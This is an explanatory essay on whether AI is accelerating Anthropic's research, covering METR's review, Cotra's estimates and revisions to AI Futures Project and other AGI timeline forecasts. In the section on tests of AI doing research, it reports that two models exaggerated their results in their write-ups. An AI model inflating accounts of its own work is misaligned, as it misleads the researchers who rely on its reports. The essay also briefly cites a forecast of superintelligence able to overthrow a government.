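Staff also voted in informal Slack polls by adding emoji to a post. On average, they said that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them 12 times as productive at their own work, up from about six times with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, objecting to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic itself says that its best-known figure, an eightfold increase in code per engineer, almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

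A twelvefold gain for individuals would not contradict a doubling for the company, however. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to the gain in researchers' productivity that it would require. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because they find better methods, which get more out of the same compute. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.
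2. To find better methods, a company needs researchers and it needs compute for experiments. Cotra treats the two as equally important, so that progress in methods grows with the square root of researchers' labour when experiments get no extra compute. Making methods improve three times as fast then takes nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary gain is larger again, perhaps ten times.

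Leaving out the last step, her assumptions give these results:

| Researchers' work is faster by | Methods improve faster by | Overall progress is faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

The top row also explains how Kwa could argue that Anthropic's researchers had become more than twice as productive, even though the company described its overall gain as "well short of" a factor of two when it announced Mythos.

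Cotra finds it striking that her estimate of ten is so close to the twelve in the Slack polls, but the two figures measure different things. Employees were judging their own tasks, including work they would not have done without AI. Cotra's calculation requires a gain in everything researchers do, including reading, thinking and talking to one another, as if they lived through ten days for every day outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defined a fourfold gain similarly and considered it very unlikely with Mythos. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers must have gained far more than fourfold by October, unless the benchmark scores overstate progress or much of the acceleration has other causes.

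### Tests of AI doing research

Evidence from actual research tasks is the best test of whether such a large gain is plausible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The odds of success nearly tripled in those seven months. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

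These figures show rapid improvement, but they do not show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving as a result. An agent that monitors a training run can save a researcher an evening of work, but it does not shorten the run. Naam found that real work at OpenAI fell further behind the benchmarks, but that comparison used a stricter standard of 80% success and covered a shorter period. Anthropic has released less detail than OpenAI, so Naam uses little of its data, and outsiders cannot tell whether the same gap between benchmarks and real work exists there.

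According to Anthropic figures reported by 80,000 Hours, Claude completed almost none of the company's research from start to finish early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, under human supervision. METR nevertheless found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers told METR they saw early signs that this might change soon.

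Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested a harder skill. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

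These failures are compatible with an acceleration, because METR attributes it mainly to AI that assists people. One researcher METR interviewed described people giving Claude ten ideas at a time to "just see what sticks". If people supply the ideas and AI makes each one easy to try, a company can still work faster with models that invent almost nothing. The tests also used public models, while Anthropic's staff have stronger ones.

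The tests are harder to reconcile with a tenfold gain in everything researchers do. If choosing an idea and interpreting the result took a fifth of a researcher's time, and AI did the rest instantly, she would be only five times as fast. For the gain to reach ten, AI would also have to help a lot with choosing ideas, perhaps by making it quick to try bad ones as well as good ones. Cotra herself says the true figure could be well below or well above ten.

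### Anthropic's threshold and its response

The difference between "almost twice" and "twice" matters to Anthropic because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safety measures to what its models can do. According to Cotra, the policy's threshold for AI research requires Anthropic to see or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. The increase must also plausibly come from AI rather than from compute or other inputs. METR's comparison is a little easier to pass than the first requirement because it uses an earlier period that may have been slow.

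In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) notes that the company had become less confident of this, partly because its tests of specific tasks were becoming saturated. A private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company had already passed that mark. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Given an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and "about two" would have been a fairer description.

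METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the report that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

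Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, replied the day METR published its findings. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's analysis of its pace and its position on the threshold.

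The roadmap argument is a reasonable case for withholding details of training methods, but a weaker one for withholding summary figures, such as the share of progress Anthropic attributes to new methods in each period. Those figures would help outsiders judge METR's 80% without telling a rival what to build. Zvi wants Congress to obtain the full report.

Anthropic first wrote in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, it said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expected from its next models. The company said only that it was evaluating the implications.

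### What could slow it down

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It considered limits on new methods, data, training compute and experiment compute. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of these limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the details here too.

The acceleration will not necessarily grow, even without an obvious bottleneck. In Cotra's account, new ideas get harder to find, and Anthropic used to make up for this by hiring people and buying compute at a fairly steady rate. Progress now uses up ideas twice as fast, but the company can't hire people much faster than before, so AI has to keep becoming more helpful just to hold progress at twice the old rate.

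Whether the pace rises further depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. Suppose each new generation of models doubles the amount of research a company can do. The next equally large improvement will arrive sooner than the last if it takes one and a half times as much research, but later if it takes three times as much. In July, METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new economic model of this feedback and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Anthropic's internal estimates of progress in training methods would be among the best evidence on this question, but Anthropic redacted them.

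Compute for experiments could be a stricter limit than Cotra's formula implies. Under her square-root formula, a company can always make up for scarce experiments with more thought, for example by designing smaller tests or stopping bad ones early. But if half the time needed to develop a new method were spent waiting for experiments that nobody could shorten, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the rate at which methods improve. In Cotra's calculation, methods must improve two and a half to three times as fast for AI to double overall progress. So if METR is right about both the doubling and its main cause, Anthropic's researchers must already be getting more out of each experiment or have found ways to run experiments faster.

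## How forecasters have moved their dates

METR published its findings on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, announced that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. In December 2025 it had moved its forecast dates later by several years. Few forecasters revise so often or explain their reasons so fully, so its record is good evidence of why forecasters change their dates.

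### From the scenario to November 2026

The group forecasts several milestones that are easy to confuse. An Automated Coder is AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a more demanding milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would beat the top human experts at virtually every mental task, and superintelligence would be far better still.

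Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised the scenario as AI passing human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* stressing that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, not their median. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
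|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI 2027 scenario | Superintelligence | Early 2028 (date in the story) |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 (median) |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | Early 2030s (median) |
| December 2025 | The group's new model | Automated Coder | May 2031 (representative date) |
| December 2025 | The group's new model | Superintelligence | July 2034 (representative date) |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (median) |
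| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 (median) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 (median) |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 (median) |
| August 2026 | Brendan Halstead | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
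| November 2026 | All the authors | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese article by 一色, is the source for the model's December dates. A reader told the group that its slip from 2027 to 2031 had reduced trust in it somewhat, but the 2027 date came from a story and the 2031 date from a new model. Kokotajlo thinks the comparison should start from 2028.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), citing The Guardian, quoted the risk expert Malcolm Murray as saying that many people had lengthened their timelines over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. By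 then, however, programmers were already handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed much of the change. New models had stayed on METR's faster trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier. All their forecasts now assume that development is as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Only some of their earlier forecasts had assumed this, so the rows of the table are not perfectly comparable.

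The group also compares events with the scenario, which begins in April 2025. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence starts about 21 months later and ends about 33 months after the beginning. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving at 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would start after 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 51 months, in mid-2029. The estimated pace depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The August update gave 70% to 90%.

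Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken its prediction. In November the group used METR's estimate to calculate that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR is right, this contribution, which is central to the scenario, had seemed far behind schedule but was ahead of it nine months later.

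### How a time horizon becomes a date

The December model turns METR's measurements into a date for an Automated Coder in roughly four steps:

1. Take the current time horizon and its doubling time.
2. Choose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
3. Decide whether later doublings will be easier or harder than earlier ones.
4. Work out the "effective compute" this requires, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and project when a company will have it. The projection allows for growth in chips and staff and for AI's own help.

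A simplified version of Kokotajlo's model shows how much his April changes mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour in February 2026. Reaching a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, would take 11 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take 44 months, until late 2029. With his earlier figures of a three-year horizon and 5.5 months per doubling, it would take 12.6 doublings and 69 months, until late 2031. His actual medians were earlier because the full model lets growth speed up.

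Lifland's requirement in December was about 125 years instead of one. That difference adds only seven doublings, or 28 months if each takes four months.

The third step can matter far more. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, 11 doublings take 27 months instead of 44, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10% longer, 11 doublings take 74 months. Thomas Kwa calculates in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) that this parameter alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 in the full model.

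The AI Futures Project argues that doubling times will shrink because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must eventually reach infinity. A physicist who commented on the group's December post replied that the horizon could keep growing exponentially even after AI became superhuman. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does ten years of it, the physicist argued, so an AI with a much longer horizon than that would already be superhuman. Kokotajlo answered that an AI starts a task ahead of a person but gains less from each extra hour. Once AI improves enough to gain as much per hour as the person, he said, the person never catches up, however long the task. He accepted that ordinary exponential growth towards a lower required horizon was also a reasonable view, and the group's model allows for it.

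Critics had made a similar complaint about the original AI 2027 model. In every run, AI's help with research accelerated progress, and in 45% of runs the doubling times also shrank independently of that help. Marcus dismissed the scenario as fiction. Kwa more usefully criticized the later model for having 33 parameters, which make it hard to understand and easy to overfit to past data. The group conceded in August that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

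It therefore began to rely more on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast in August, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives spring 2028. If engineers were only 1.04 times as fast, roughly what METR's second trial found for its new participants, the same calculation gives spring 2030. That two-year difference is still large, but much smaller than the 21 years between 2028 and 2049.

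Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue. But he had chosen the parameters for all three, and the group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced such choices.

### A model with eight parameters

Kwa's alternative uses the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, instead of time horizons. It assumes that f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People do only the remaining tasks, which multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − f), or by 2 when AI does half the tasks and 100 when it does 99%. More labour and computing power improve AI methods faster, which raises f again, although each improvement is harder to find than the last.

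The shape of the curve determines much of the result. On such a curve, the odds f/(1 − f) multiply by 2.7 each time effective compute grows by some fixed factor, which Kwa puts between about 4.5 and 67. Going from 50% to 99% multiplies the odds by 99, which takes 4.6 such steps. He initially assumes that methods become five times as efficient each year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At that constant pace, the 4.6 steps take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. His simulations also include help from AI and slower growth in the supply of computing power after 2029, and their median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

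Kwa deliberately made the model conservative. In it, growth in the time horizon never becomes faster than exponential, AI never automates all tasks, and extra work on automated tasks cannot make up for a shortage of human work on the others. He still thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down. But he built the model in about 15 hours and took many of its values from other forecasting models and from asking around, so its agreement with those models is only modest support for them. He also doubts that anyone can test it against past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

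### What the November update did

METR's central estimates imply that AI made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast in the autumn of 2026. With even the most aggressive author's parameters, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, first tried several simple ways of estimating when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

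| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
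| Use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if AI's improvement of its own software can sustain itself | Some time in 2027 |

They then returned to the full model, which produces many possible futures by drawing each parameter from a range of values. They kept only the runs in which AI's contribution matched METR's 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for reaching the milestone was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the remaining runs than in a typical run that matched only the November figure.

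Filtering is a standard way to learn from a surprise, but it works badly if the model has an error that no choice of parameters can fix. The surviving runs come from the edge of the model's range of outcomes. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September, which fits poorly with the limits METR found in what AI could contribute on its own.

The filter also treats 1.7 as if METR had measured it. At the low end of METR's range, with the same 80% share for AI, AI's own contribution is only about 1.2 times. The simple methods provide little independent confirmation, because several use Anthropic's figures. The authors wrote quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

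Lifland and colleagues considered wrong parameters and missing mechanisms as reasons for the surprise, but their preliminary analysis reached no firm conclusion. The December revision suggests one likely cause. The group had lengthened its forecasts largely because it expected less speed-up before full automation, but METR reported a large one. Zvi thinks many forecasters were also correcting an earlier failure to take the companies' own statements seriously. The August update offers some support for this. In April, Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in coding speed, but Kokotajlo used a factor of two. He had good reason to discount a self-report, however, given how wrong the developers in METR's first trial had been.

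### How far other forecasters moved

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board, had shortened his timelines before METR's report. According to Wiblin, he wrote in March 2026 that the world was around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines, and that transformative AI within one to four years was consistent with existing trends. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that by November Christiano saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed development. Patel, who spent much of 2025 explaining why models were not yet useful, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

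Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has found evidence for both slower and faster progress. In August 2025, he wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then. Progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but much larger training runs had not produced very large jumps. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why he thought Anthropic's forecast was unlikely to come true. In 2026 he began to expect faster progress, partly because of the large programming projects that Redwood Research described. He had expected AI's time horizon on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than 20 times.

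Zvi also shortened his timelines in November, but he puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Mother Jones reports that even most people who fear extreme risks from AI expect them in a few years, not within months. It also points out that this group is small. Christiano, for example, is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. When people in the same circle change their minds after reading the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

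The sceptics have three main objections. Naam argues that AI performs much worse on real research tasks than the forecasts assume. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an economic argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Others quoted by Mother Jones say that METR's published report leaves out too much for outsiders to rely on it. Naam had also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's report weakens that argument but not the others, since a company can double its pace for a year and still face rising costs.

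*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. A sceptic can accept that AI will do a growing share of AI research without accepting that this will happen in 2027. Most of the disagreement about November's dates is about timing rather than direction.

The large surveys give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the experts on its LEAP panel in April and May 2026. It reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, expected it in 2050. The middle half of the distribution ran from 2039 to 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. Combining the experts' figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. At the end of 2025, Metaculus's date was November 2033, which is between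 the panel's dates and the AI Futures Project's.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | End of 2025 | AGI | November 2033 |
| Kwa | February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
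| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |

The panel's views have also shifted, but only slightly. LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

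### How much of the gap is a matter of definition?

LEAP's experts give 2050 as the date for AGI, while the AI Futures Project gives 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, so the 23-year gap doesn't directly measure how much they disagree. LEAP's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and more than half the panel must agree that it exists. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to be good at AI research, and a company could keep it secret.

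On the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the extra requirements add little time. TED-AI would be at least as capable as LEAP's AGI, and the project's forecasters give it a 35% to 65% chance of existing before 2028. Even if selling it cheaply and convincing the panel took another three or four years, the different milestones would explain only about five of the 23 years. The six months between the panel's answers and the METR report also explain little, since Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was already the end of 2028 in August.

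Definitions could matter much more to someone who expects AI that can do AI research to lead only slowly to AI that can do other work. That person could accept Kwa's 2032 date for automated research and still expect AGI in 2050. How large a gap definitions explain therefore depends on how quickly one would lead to the other, and forecasters disagree about that too.

Forecasts also differ for milestones with identical definitions. LEAP's median expert expected an eight-hour time horizon in 2030, but extrapolating from Claude Mythos Preview's May 2026 result with a four-month doubling time would have put it in autumn 2026.

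The wording of a question can also produce a gap between forecasts when nobody disagrees. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 date in the previous year's survey. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 69 years later, in 2116, although an occupation is presumably just a collection of tasks. These shifts are a reason not to treat such dates as precise.

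### Why long timelines remain possible

Wiblin's timelines shortened by about a year in the first half of 2026. In January, he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027 and thought it would start to become plausible in 2029 or 2030. By July, he could imagine it in 2027 and thought it plausible in 2028. He still saw "a very real chance" of a slower course lasting until the mid-2030s because of four open questions.

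Nobody knows how many skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without people. It might need to match everyone at Anthropic, including the rare researchers with the best ideas, or many fast copies might be enough even if they are mediocre at some parts of the job. The question is urgent because OpenAI's agents succeed more often at some research tasks than at others, and one weak skill could hold up the rest or hardly matter.

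Current models may also lack something essential that today's training can't easily supply. Wiblin gives as examples the ability to learn from few examples, to cope with situations very unlike the training data, and to have original insights. The mathematical results since July make it less likely that models lack originality completely, but they provide little evidence about whether models can learn from few examples, since mathematics has a vast literature to train on.

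Wiblin's third uncertainty is how much training on checkable tasks improves other skills. If it helps a lot, more of the same training could eventually produce a competent shop manager. If it helps only a little, AI could become a superhuman programmer but remain poor at running a business or directing a research programme. AI companies may know the answer from their own experiments, but he has not seen them publish it.

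Automating research might not speed it up very much. Replacing Anthropic's whole staff with AI might only double its pace if researchers mostly wait for computing power, though it could also make the company 10 or 20 times as fast. METR saw no bottleneck in the coming year, but that doesn't show how fast a fully automated company would go.

Wiblin adds that AI companies have bought more chips partly by diverting production from phones, games and other uses. By 2030 AI will take a huge share of the chips and memory that manufacturers produce, so computing power can't keep growing this way. If AI has not taken over AI research by then, he expects progress to slow. So if the milestone doesn't arrive in the next few years, it could take much longer than the current trend suggests.

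### Responsive or unreliable?

A forecaster who never changed her dates after the events of 2025 and 2026 would be ignoring evidence, but one who changes them often may be overreacting. There is a way to check. If she uses evidence well, she can't predict which way she will move next, because if she could, she would move now. Her probabilities also shouldn't swing too much. If she first gives an event probability p, the squares of all her later changes, up to the final 0 or 1, should add up to p(1 − p) on average.

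Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving in 2027, then lowers it to 15%, raises it to 25% and finally to 60%. The squared changes add up to 0.16. If the milestone arrives, the last step from 60% to 100% brings the total to 0.32, and if it doesn't, the step to zero brings it to 0.52. Both totals exceed the 0.21 expected from a starting forecast of 30%, which suggests some overreaction, but one event proves little. The AI Futures Project has published many forecasts and could run this test on them properly after more of their dates have passed.

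For now, the reasons for each change are more informative. The group changed its dates in April mainly because of new measurements, and in November mainly because of METR's report. The December change came largely from redesigning the model, which shows how much the dates depended on its assumptions. Kokotajlo's intuition at the time favoured earlier dates, but he trusted the model more. Lifland, by contrast, had departed from the model behind AI 2027. Its median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In August he was glad he had, but three months later he expected a more demanding milestone in 2027.

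The group responds quickly to evidence and reports its mistakes openly enough for others to find them. But its models did not anticipate the evidence that changed its forecasts most, and a surprise with a probability below 4% is a reason to trust the next model's precise date less, whether that date moves earlier or later.

Its dates also depend on political change, which it is probably worse at predicting. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that many of the methods that work for technical progress fail for political change. The November dates are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies do slow AI development, 2027 could pass without the milestone and leave the technical forecast untested.

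If nobody intervenes, the end of 2027 will test the forecasts, though some outcomes would be stronger evidence than others. In *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to call the forecasters discredited if the year ends uneventfully, but thinks they should lose only some credit. Suppose one forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a 60% chance and a sceptic gives it 5%. The forecaster's probability that it arrives is 12 times the sceptic's, while the sceptic's probability that it doesn't is only 2.4 times the forecaster's, so its arrival would be the stronger evidence.
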